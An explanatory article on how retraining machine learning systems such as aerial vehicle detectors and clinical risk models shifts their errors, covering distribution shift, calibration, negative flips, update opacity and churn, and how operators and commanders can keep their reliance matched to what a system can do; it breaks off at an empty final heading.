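# Trust in machine learning systems that are retrained: how users and commanders can learn the limits of a deployed system

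## How a system depends on its training data, and what it means to trust it

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such systems to find vehicles in drone footage, and hospitals use them to predict which discharged patients will soon return. Usually a person reads the output and decides what to do, so that person needs to know where the system tends to be right and where it tends to be wrong. This knowledge goes out of date because developers periodically retrain the system on new examples, and the new version makes different mistakes. Users and commanders therefore have to learn the system's limits again after each change, and how they can do so is a question for computer science, psychology and military testing.

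### From labelled examples to a model

A system that detects vehicles in aerial video, for example, processes one frame at a time. For each frame, it outputs a set of boxes and the probability that each box contains a vehicle.

To build a vehicle detector, people first look through aerial images and mark the vehicles by hand. These marks are called labels, and the images and labels together are the training data. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of Selwyn, in New Zealand, and of Utah, labeled in this way. The New Zealand training set contains about 1.45 million small image squares, of which fewer than 20,000 include a vehicle.

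The detector is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs an image through the formula, compares the resulting boxes with the marks people made, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more images, many thousands of times. Nobody gives the program a definition of a car, and any pattern that helps separate the marked squares from the rest will lower the error. The finished model may therefore depend on the car's outline, its shadow, or the strip of asphalt underneath.

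A formula with that many parameters can simply memorise its training images, so a low error on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. The usual remedy, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) set out for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, is to keep some labelled images out of training. Developers typically withhold 10–20% of their training data as validation data and use it to choose between candidate models. A separate evaluator keeps the test data hidden from the developers and uses it to estimate the error on new images of the same sort. The estimate is fair only as long as nobody uses the result to adjust the model. After that, the test images have served as training images, and the estimated error is too low. Fang and colleagues also separated their sets geographically, reserving one of nine areas in Selwyn for testing so that no detector could score well by having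 seen the same street before.

A test set is a sample, so the estimate covers only images from the same population, with the same terrain, season and camera. Fang and colleagues also trained four common detector designs on the New Zealand images and ran them on images from Utah, where they scored between 53.1% and 63.2% on AP50, a measure that rewards a detector for finding vehicles and penalises false alarms. The same designs scored at least 25.7% higher when trained on Utah images. Utah has sandy, rocky ground and a fair number of off-road vehicles, while the New Zealand images mostly show town vehicles on a regular road network.

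The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, names two goals for training data. Each example should be a genuine instance of what the system will meet (soundness), and the examples together should cover all of it (completeness). Completeness is much harder to achieve because no one can collect real examples of situations that have not happened yet.

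Even within the tested conditions, a single score is an average. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 artificial aerial images, sorted them by type of scene and ran nine trained detectors on them. All nine did worse than their own average in urban scenes, and seven did worse in industrial ones. An operator who knows only the average will expect too much of a detector over a city. Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to tell operators the conditions in which a model was tested, so that operators know where to expect the measured performance.

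### When conditions change

Distribution shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those its training data came from. It takes many forms, but new terrain, a new sensor angle and a new kind of object matter especially to the vehicle detector.

A network that recognizes vehicles in radar images can lose most of its accuracy on terrain that was not in its training data. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to identify which of 40 civilian vehicle types appeared in a radar image, a task where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. The training images showed vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8% of the time on held-back images from those same scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory site, a town and woodland.

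Shaya then blanked out parts of the images to find the cause. A network that saw only the background, with the vehicle removed, still named the vehicle correctly in 75.6% of the images from the familiar scenes, but in 6.9% of those from the new ones. The network could use the background to identify vehicles in familiar scenes, but the background misled it in new ones, where accuracy rose to 30.8% when the network saw the vehicle without most of its surroundings. That is still very poor, so the background explains only part of the loss. The work is a single-author preprint, but the creators of the image collection had already published scores between 12.9% and 33.6% for comparable networks on the same change of scene.

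Changing the viewing angle lowers accuracy in a similar way. In another experiment, Shaya varied how steeply the radar looked down at the vehicles and kept the amount of training data constant. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Ordinary cameras illustrate the reason. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports that models trained on photographs from the ground recognise objects by side features such as car wheels, which are not visible from directly above. Some of the loss may come from the angle itself rather than its absence from the training data, since certain views are harder for any detector. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) reports better detection from drones looking straight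 down than from drones with the camera tilted at 30 degrees, where objects hide one another more.

A detector may overlook a vehicle of a type that nobody labelled, or it may label the vehicle as a type from its training data. Shaya tested a similar case by removing a few vehicle types from the training images at the test angle and leaving the other types in. The network named the missing types correctly 9.0% of the time and assigned most of their images to types that had training images at that angle. It named the missing types correctly more often (22.4%) when no type had training images at that angle, so adding images of most types made it worse at recognizing the rest.

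### Confidence, and why it can stay high

It would help if the detector's probabilities dropped whenever its accuracy did. A detector is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of predictions that score 0.8 and are correct about 80% of the time. The invented figures below are for 400 boxes that a detector drew on familiar ground and 400 that it drew on new ground.

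| Confidence attached to the box | Boxes | Correct on familiar ground | Correct on new ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 (95%) | 130 (65%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 45 (45%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |

On familiar ground, the calibration is perfect. On new ground, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30, 35 and 20 points, with an average of about 29 points when weighted by the number of boxes. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The operator sees only the left-hand column, which is the same in both places.

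Real measurements show the same pattern. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports on a network calibrated on two collections of digit images. Its expected calibration error was 1.5 points on those collections and 16.2 points on a third. This average does not show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident, and a shift in the data can cause either.

For unfamiliar objects, however, there is a mechanical reason to expect too much confidence. Suppose the detector also sorts vehicles into cars, trucks and buses. Inside the model each class receives a raw score *z*, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

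p(truck) = exp(z_truck) / [exp(z_car) + exp(z_truck) + exp(z_bus)]

With scores of 1 for car, 5 for truck and 0 for bus, the probability of "truck" is about 98%. If every score were ten lower, all three classes would fit badly, but the probability of "truck" would still be about 98%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, which do not include "none of these".

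In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a classifier on 50 aircraft variants and showed it 50 others. Among the unknown aircraft that the classifier labeled with at least 90% confidence, a common filter that rejects low-confidence answers accepted 86.9% as known types. For bird species the figure was 44.2%. Replacing an older image model with a newer one raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknown aircraft that it accepted as known types from 48.4% to 86.9%.

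This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Wiles and colleagues, summarised in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), that larger models with more pretraining tend to be both more accurate and better calibrated on shifted data. Both findings can be true, because a model can be accurate on shifted data only if the right answer is among its options, and Chen and colleagues studied objects for which it is not.

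Sometimes a system's confidence does fall as it should when the data are unfamiliar. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a roadside system that withholds its answer when its confidence is low. On 311 images from an unfamiliar source, it withheld the answer for 25.0% of minivans, up from 2.4%, and most of its drop in performance on minivans came from these abstentions rather than from misclassifications. An operator cannot tell from the probability on the screen whether a given case is like the minivans or like the aircraft. To find out, somebody has to collect and label images from the new conditions and compare the system's answers with the labels. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards does not restore accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration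 improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector place objects less accurately.

### Why developers retrain, and three ways a system changes

The National Academies describe such a system as going through a cycle of training, use and retraining. Developers retrain when the system performs differently in use than tests led them to expect, typically because conditions have changed or it has met something missing from the training data. They also retrain when there is a new sensor or threat, when they discover that people labelled some of the old examples wrongly, or when they want to fill known gaps. Panev and colleagues, after finding the types of scene their model handled poorly, added a few thousand real images of those scenes to training sets at least ten times as large. In eight of nine cases, the score on their artificial images rose, by up to 13%.

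In periodic retraining, developers gather new examples, train the model away from the field, evaluate the result and send it out as a new version. They often fine-tune, which means adjusting the existing model on a smaller set of examples. The model stays fixed between versions, so what a user learns about it in March still applies in April if no update has come and the conditions are the same.

A system that learns while in use has no such fixed periods, because it adjusts its own parameters as new information arrives. This lets it follow changing conditions without waiting for a release, but the National Academies call the arrangement "particularly vexing for testing", since the system keeps changing after each test.

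Developers may also replace the old model with a newly built one, which can have the same overall score but different weaknesses. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss the difference. Shaya compared two networks with different designs and different pretraining, which scored 90.8% and 91.3% on the ordinary test. With the vehicle blanked out, they scored 63.3% and 67.5%, so the second network relied more on the background. On new terrain, the second network scored 16.8% and the first 22.8%. The creators of the image collection had found the opposite order on new terrain, which suggests that details of training affect the result as much as the design does.

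### Trust and reliance

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before neural networks became common. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the detector's box or switching the detector on. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust the detector but have no time to set it up, or doubt it but use it anyway because the workload is unmanageable without it.

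Another much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions: people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. An operator whose opinion of the detector stays the same could then reasonably follow it in a traffic count but not when a strike depends on the answer.

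Users can rely on a system too much or too little, so increasing trust is not a goal in itself. Over-reliance means accepting the system's wrong answers. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Such cases often involve automation bias, a tendency to prefer a machine's answer to other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence. Under-reliance means rejecting right answers, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automatic controllers.

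Lee and See want trust to correspond to the system's capabilities. They call this calibration too, but here the term applies to the user's attitude rather than the machine's probabilities. They add that trust should have resolution, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It should also have specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions and times rather than to the machine as a whole. An operator with specific trust might accept the detector's boxes over farmland but check every one over a town.

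For retrained systems, trust is justified when a person's reliance matches what the system can do in the current conditions and is based on evidence of what it can do. A match without evidence is not enough. Someone who accepts every box the detector draws, and happens to be flying over ground like that in the training data, relies on it to the right degree only by luck. That person will also accept every box over the next valley, even if the ground there is different.

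The operator and the commander both have to make this judgment, but about different things. The operator accepts or overrides each output. The commander decides whether, where and for what purpose to use the detector, relying mostly on test reports and other people's accounts. A careful operator cannot fully make up for a commander's mistake, because checking the detector's boxes reveals false alarms but not the vehicles it missed. Those omissions may be the larger danger under shift. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector, trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another, erred mostly by missing objects. The commander can also rely on the detector too little, for instance by withdrawing it everywhere after it failed in one town.

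Users and commanders each work from a mental model, a working idea of where the system succeeds and where it fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) represent this model as a function that labels an input "true" if the user trusts the system to be right on it and "false" otherwise. A user with a perfect model would override all of the system's wrong answers and none of its right ones. Real users build a rougher model from experience, and to do so they need to find out afterwards whether the system was right, which a drone operator may never do. An update changes where the system fails but not the user's mental model, so researchers also measure an update's compatibility, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version keeps.

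## Why a better version can make its users perform worse

An update can make a detector more accurate and still lead its operator to make fewer correct decisions. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in an experiment with users, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that it can happen.

### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose an evaluator runs two versions of a detector on the same 1,000 labelled images. The old version is right on 900 of them and the new one on 930. The evaluator then sorts the images by which version got them right:

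| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The 40 images that only the old version got right are called negative flips, and the 70 that only the new version got right are gains. The new total equals the old total, minus the negative flips, plus the gains: 930 = 900 − 40 + 70.

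A developer who reports that accuracy rose from 90% to 93% has reported only that gains exceed negative flips by 30. There could be anywhere from 0 negative flips and 30 gains to 70 negative flips and 100 gains. The maximum is 70 negative flips because the new version makes only 70 errors. To find the actual number, somebody has to run both versions on the same images and compare the answers one by one.

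The compatibility of this update is 860/900, or 95.6%. Researchers also report the share of negative flips, but they divide by different totals. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 4.0%. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) applies the same formula to models retrained on a mixture of old and new data. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which here gives 4.4%. Their cases are pairs of patients that a model has to rank by risk. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which here is 40/70, or 57%. These three percentages describe the same 40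 images, so a buyer comparing two suppliers needs to know what each supplier divided by.

Yan and colleagues point out that reducing errors and reducing negative flips are separate goals. An exact copy of the old version would have no negative flips, but it would not reduce errors. A new version with far fewer errors can still make some that the old one did not.

A negative flip matters more when the user trusted the system on that case. Bansal and colleagues therefore start by defining compatibility for a single user. An update is locally compatible if the new version is right on every input where the old version was right and this user trusted it. It is globally compatible if the new version is right wherever the old one was, whoever the user is. The 95.6% measures how close the update comes to global compatibility. Developers usually have to rely on this measure because they cannot track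 what each user has learned. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which discharged patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she still trusts it on them.

### A team that loses right answers

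An operator reviews 800 daytime and 200 night-time images with a detector's help. The old version is right on all 800 day images but only 100 of the night ones. The operator has noticed this, so she accepts the day answers and checks every night image herself. When she checks an image, she replaces the detector's answer with her own, which is right 90% of the time. The new version is right on 760 day images and 190 night images.

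| | Day images right (of 800) | Night images right (of 200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Old version, operator checks night images | 800 | 180 | 980 |
| New version alone, or operator accepts everything | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| New version, operator still checks night images | 760 | 180 | 940 |
| New version, operator checks day images instead | 720 | 190 | 910 |
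| New version, operator checks everything | 720 | 180 | 900 |

On its own, the new version gets 50 more images right than the old one. But if the operator keeps her habit, the team gets 940 right instead of 980. If she decides only by whether an image was taken by day or at night, her best option is to accept all of the new version's answers, which gets 950 right.

The loss of 40 answers has two causes. She loses 10 because she still checks night images out of habit, although the detector is now right on 95% of them and she is right on only 90%. She can recover these by no longer checking night images. She loses the other 30 because the detector's errors have become harder to predict. All the old version's errors were on night images, which anyone can recognize. The new version is wrong on 5% of day images and 5% of night images, so she can no longer use the time of day to decide which answers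 to check.

If the new errors had some other visible sign, she could do better than before. Suppose the new version gets 40 day images wrong, and these are exactly the ones with snow on the ground. If she knew this, she could check the snowy images and accept the rest. She would get 760 + 36 + 190 = 986 right, six more than with the old version.

The compatibility score does not distinguish between harmful and harmless flips here. If the new version is still right on all 100 night images that the old one got right, its 40 negative flips are all by day, and its compatibility is 860/900. A different update could also score 950 with 40 negative flips, but have them all at night, with 800 day images and 150 night images right. Its compatibility would also be 860/900, but the operator who checks every night image would still get 980 right, because she never relied on the answers that changed.

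So far the count has ignored the work of checking. With the old version the operator examined 200 images, and with the new one she can accept everything and examine none. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, include this work in a formula. A right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and checking costs λ points. If the user's own accuracy is *a*, she should accept an answer when the probability that it is right is at least

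a − λ / (1 + β)

With *a* = 0.9, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.85. The operator should check the old version's night answers, which are right half the time, and accept all of the new version's answers. She then scores 980 − 20 − 20 = 940 points with the old version and 950 − 50 = 900 with the new one, so the update is a loss. If each check deducts 0.5 points instead, she should still do the same, but her score with the old version falls to 860 and the update becomes worthwhile. If checks still deduct 0.5 points and a wrong answer deducts nine points instead of one, the old version is better again, by 700 to 500. The same update can therefore suit a traffic count and harm a task where a mistaken identification can kill people.

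Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy. They also trained models to maximise the team's expected points instead of accuracy. On hospital mortality data, one such model was 0.4 points less accurate but had higher expected team utility, a measure that credits a model with the probability it gave to the correct answer. When they counted actual right and wrong decisions, the team's score fell from 0.80 to 0.765. It fell on all four of their real datasets and rose only on artificial ones. No people took part in the experiments, and the formula assumes a rational user who is equally accurate on every case and can rely on the system's stated confidence. The argument that users benefit from predictable errors is sound, but these experiments do not show that developers can produce such errors by training for them.

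### Hatherley's argument about update opacity

The operator could restore some of the lost answers if she knew what had changed. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Hatherley (2025) argues that users often cannot know this. For example, a doctor may receive one diagnosis for a patient and, after an update, a different one for a second patient with the same findings. Update opacity means that even an expert cannot say why the two versions answered differently. This differs from the familiar problem that nobody can tell why a neural network gave its answer, because a good explanation of today's answer may not explain why it differs from last month's. Hatherley concludes that update opacity makes it harder for users to resolve such conflicts and slows their relearning, and that both can lead to avoidable errors.

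The argument starts from the premise that models need updating. A model trained on earlier data becomes less accurate when a hospital replaces its record software, new people move into a district, or a celebrity's illness brings in patients who would otherwise have stayed at home. This premise is well supported, as the earlier examples of new terrain and new viewing angles illustrate. But it shows only that developers must change something, and some changes disturb users much less than full retraining does.

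Hatherley then claims that even a small update can change a system's answers greatly, and that the newer answer is not right just because it is newer. Training is sensitive to small differences. Yan and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in the random numbers training started from, and the two had the same accuracy but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. The table of 1,000 images also shows that a user can infer little from newness. If each question has only two possible answers, the versions disagree on 110 images, and the new one is right on 70 of these, or 64%. An operator who applies the new version's overall accuracy of 93% to an answer that has just changed will trust that answer far too much.

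With large networks, nobody can say why an answer changed. Hatherley suggests that institutions might often do better with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, and disputes the common view that these must be less accurate. But a readable model does not guarantee that its users will understand an update. Siddappa and colleagues studied models that predict which emergency-department patients a hospital will admit, and added laboratory results that only some patients had. Some of the models were linear formulas, which multiply each measurement by a weight and add the results, so a statistician could compare the old and new weights directly. After the update, an alert list of the riskiest 20% of visits caught more of the admitted patients overall. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, it caught only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% when the researchers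 retrained the model on the old kinds of data. The untested patients had to compete for places with tested patients whose scores had risen, but a doctor at the bedside would see only that a sick patient was missing from the list.

The weakest premise is that users need to understand how and why the system's reasoning changed. The operator in the example could correct her habit if somebody told her that the detector is now right 95% of the time by day and by night, and could avoid most of the day errors if she also knew that they occur in snow. She would not need to know why in either case. Reasons might help her guess what the detector will do in untested conditions, but in familiar conditions she mainly needs to know where the errors now occur.

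*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) moves in this direction by dropping Hatherley's earlier requirement for a full causal explanation. A user needs to understand enough to recognise what matters about the change and act on it. The paper describes three ways this can fail: nobody recorded the information, the user cannot get it in time, or it is too technical to use. In the paper's invented example, an update to a stroke-triage system slightly improves its overall score but makes it recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients. The paper proposes a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ, with details one tap away.

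They would show such a notice only when the system's measured properties had moved more than a set distance from their values at deployment, since users would soon ignore notices about every change. Whether an update triggers a notice therefore depends heavily on what the developers measure. For the day and night detector, overall accuracy moves from 0.90 to 0.95, a distance of 0.05. If the developers record accuracy by day and by night separately, the distances are 0.05 and 0.45, which add up to 0.50. With a threshold of 0.1, the operator would get a notice only if the developers recorded the two separately. The rule also fails when one update moves the system far from its original behaviour and the next moves it back. The return triggers no notice, although users who have adapted to the version in between must adapt again.

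Hatherley considers other remedies and finds limits in each. An explanation that compares the two versions would only approximate their real workings and might make users overconfident. A written report with every release adds to the reader's workload and becomes impractical if releases come every other day. Developers can aim for high compatibility, but they may have to give up some of the improvement. In some fields they cannot count the flips. Doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis or test for it, for instance, so nobody can be certain which of a sepsis model's old answers were right.

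Human experts change their minds too, and doctors may follow revised guidelines without knowing the reasons for them. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes by people also cause harm, and cites the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, while a single software update may affect millions of decisions at once. This distinction is convincing for colleagues but less so for guidelines, which also reach many people at once and offer no way to ask questions. The comparison with guidelines suggests that institutions should explain both guideline revisions and software updates better.

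### Users relearn

Some of the loss is temporary, because practice can correct outdated habits. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, performance settled again after the disruption, and Hatherley agrees that users eventually adapt. In the day and night example, though, relearning takes the team only from 940 to 950, because operators cannot learn to predict errors that have no sign they can see.

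Relearning also takes time and requires feedback. If the new version gets one in 20 daytime images wrong, an operator who learns the truth about every image must see 59 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If she learns the truth about only one image in ten, she needs to see about 590. The next update may arrive before she has finished. Users may not suspect that they have something to learn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse.

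Organisations could train users after each update, but Bansal and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. If updates are frequent, the training would take too much of experts' time. A single update may also change the system's behaviour in many places, and developers often cannot summarise those changes in terms that a person can use.

### Users rarely understood the old version

Users may have had little knowledge of the old version's limits to lose. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, cites research by Green and Chen in which people could not judge how accurate a system's advice was or adjust their reliance accordingly. The review calls people "cognitively incapable" of doing this reliably. That is too strong as a general claim, since users in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues learned when to trust a simple system, but many real systems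 are much harder to learn.

The day and night example shows how much depends on this. If the operator still checks 200 images but picks them at random, the team gets 720 + 180 = 900 right with the old version and 760 + 180 = 940 with the new one. More generally, if *k* of her 200 checks fall on night images, the team gets 880 + *k*/2 right with the old version, where *k* is about 40 if she picks at random and 200 if she has perfect knowledge. With the new version the team gets 940 right whichever images she checks, because the error rate is the same by day and by night. The update therefore lowers the team's total only when *k* is above 120.

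The objection therefore limits the argument but does not refute it. An update like this one harms operators who knew the old version well and helps those who did not. Hatherley likewise considers update opacity most serious for users who already know a system and are confident in it. A commander who wants to know how much an update will hurt performance would first have to learn how well the operators had predicted the old version's errors, which no test of the detector alone can measure.

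### Freezing the model

To avoid this harm, an organisation might stop updating its model. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on medical devices, describes the traditional "locked" model, which always gives the same result for the same input. Locking prevents negative flips completely, but it does not keep the model's accuracy constant, because the inputs change.

The day and night example gives a rough idea of how long freezing remains worthwhile. The team gets 980 right with the old version and at most 950 with the new one. If conditions gradually change so that the frozen detector makes mistakes by day, and the operator keeps accepting its day answers, the advantage is gone after 30 such mistakes, or 3.75% of the day images. This assumes that the new version stays as accurate in the new conditions. A commander would need to compare how fast conditions in the field are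 changing with how much an update would disrupt the team, and the detector comes with neither figure.

Freezing the software does not keep the operator's mental model accurate either. She learned that the detector is right by day, but this becomes false as conditions change. Somebody can warn her when an update is released, but a gradual decline happens on no particular date, so she will hear about it only if somebody keeps testing the frozen version. The system's users may contribute to the decline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that clinicians change their decisions as they come to trust or distrust an algorithm, and these decisions shape the data it later receives.

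Regular updating can keep a model accurate through moderate change. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes simulations in which researchers suddenly weakened the link between patients' data and their outcomes while a monitoring program checked for a drop in the model's quality. When they halved the strength of this link and retrained the model continually, the program raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often corrected the model before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger one. The simulations did not include users, but a user of such a system might get no alarm while the model changed repeatedly.

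Ferrario and Hatherley reject a general halt to updates for these reasons, and developers also have options other than freezing a model or fully retraining it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, reports that simple recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities a model gives, was usually enough for several clinical models, and that only major shifts required full retraining. If recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, a doctor who has learned which patients the model ranks too low can still use that knowledge, although the number of patients who cross the alarm threshold may change. If the order is wrong, recalibration does not help and developers have to retrain the model.

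## Measurements of how new training data changes a system's errors

In a typical retraining cycle, developers look for cases the system gets wrong, select and label new examples, mix them with the old data, train, and compare the result with the version in use. Every step before the comparison can move errors from one kind of case to another, usually without anyone intending it.

### Choosing and labelling new examples

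Developers usually start looking for errors in the system's own output, which shows false alarms but not missed vehicles. Suppose a set of frames contains 100 vehicles on open ground and 100 under trees, and the detector finds 80 of those on open ground and 50 of those under trees. To save labour, the developers use its confirmed detections as labels for the next training set and treat everything else in the frames as background. Half of the vehicles under trees are then labelled as background. A detector trained on these labels will probably find fewer vehicles under trees, which leaves fewer labels for the version after that. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape its later training data. To break it, the developers need labels that do not depend on the detector, for instance from people who search randomly chosen frames.

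Feedback is more direct when a system's outputs become its training examples. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, repeatedly trained language models on text produced by the previous generation, and the rarer content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that developers could avoid the collapse by adding the artificial data to the original human data instead of replacing it.

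The balance between classes affects a system's errors even if every label is right. Suppose trucks make up 10% of the vehicles in the training data, and a certain blurred shape is three times as common among trucks as among other vehicles. For an image with that shape, a calibrated model gives odds of 3 × 10/90 that the vehicle is a truck, a probability of 25%. If the developers add truck images until trucks make up half of the data, the odds for the same image rise to 3 × 50/50, a probability of 75%, and the model's answer changes to "truck". The new version will recognise more trucks in the field and also mistake more other vehicles for trucks.

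Developers who want more data than they can check by hand may take labels from web pages or hurried annotators, and these labels are often wrong. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, simulated an update with such labels for a model that reads single letters and digits. They trained the first version on 4,960 correctly labelled images and the second on 24,800 images with 25% label noise, which swapped "i" with "l" and "o" with zero. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit zero and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l". It also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", which the swaps had not touched, so a developer who checked only the characters with doubtful labels would have missed that drop.

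Comparing accuracy class by class does not always expose the damage either. Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after reversing some of the labels on training reviews that contained the word "comedy". When they reversed between 40% and 47% of these labels, the update improved accuracy on both positive and negative reviews but lowered it on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when no labels were reversed. A list of the flips would have led even a developer who had never thought of grouping reviews by genre to the problem.

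### Forgetting and replay

A model uses the same parameters for every example, so an adjustment that helps with one can harm another. If developers fine-tune the vehicle detector only on snowy scenes, nothing in the training penalises new mistakes in the desert, and the detector's accuracy there may fall sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing old examples in with the new ones so that any change that harms the old cases raises the training error.

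A model needs more replay (old data mixed into the new) when the new data differ more from the old. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, used 5% old text when the new text was also in English and 25% when it was in German. With a suitable training schedule, the resulting models matched the average performance of models retrained from scratch on all the data.

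Matching the average does not prevent flips, however. In their tests with added data, Srivastava and colleagues kept every old example and started training from the old version's parameters, which amounts to complete replay. This consistently gave better compatibility than starting afresh, but negative flips remained. In a separate experiment, they found that much the same cases are unstable within one training run and between versions. On cases that became negative flips, the model went from right to wrong between consecutive passes through the training data 1.77 times on average, compared with 0.56 times on cases that both versions got right.

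Researchers disagree about whether forgetting can be predicted from how far an update moves a model's outputs. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found this distance a strong and consistent predictor, and Howard Chen and colleagues, who found it limited and inconsistent. Both groups studied total forgetting after controlled fine-tuning, so an operator could not tell from their results which answers to doubt.

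Adding new classes can increase errors on the old ones, because the model must divide the same range of appearances among more answers. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained a classifier on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs, and then trained another of the same design on all 100. On images of the original 50 classes, the error rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, and 14.0% of those images were negative flips. Some of the increase in error is unavoidable, since choosing among 100 answers is harder than choosing among 50. In a smaller demonstration, adding the class "dog" disturbed what the model had learned about cats. Somebody who adds a new type of truck to the vehicle detector should expect most of the resulting errors among the old types of truck.

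### Random variation between training runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models, like the pair of networks that disagreed on a tenth of their test images. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) attributes the randomness to the parameters' starting values, the random batches of examples, the data preprocessing, and the hardware.

Small models also vary. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of simple linear models to predict credit risk, and the models in each pair differed only in their random numbers. On average, the models were right 70.5% of the time. The second model in a pair typically got 5.5% of the first one's right answers wrong, which is about 77 negative flips among 1,973 test cases. About 22% of the second model's errors were new. Over many pairs, the flips affected about 800 different cases, so which cases a particular update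 broke was largely due to chance. The models had low confidence in most of these cases but not all, and a user is most likely to accept the more confident answers without checking.

Churn is the share of cases on which the models before and after retraining give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives a general explanation for it. For most problems, many models fit the data almost equally well but conflict on individual cases, and retraining replaces one of these models with another. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the old and new models' error rates.

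Developers can identify some of the unstable cases before an update by training the current model once more on a random resample of its training data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested this on eight chemistry datasets. On all of them, disagreement between the two models was a better predictor of which answers would change than one model's own uncertainty.

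### Flip rates from 2016 to 2026

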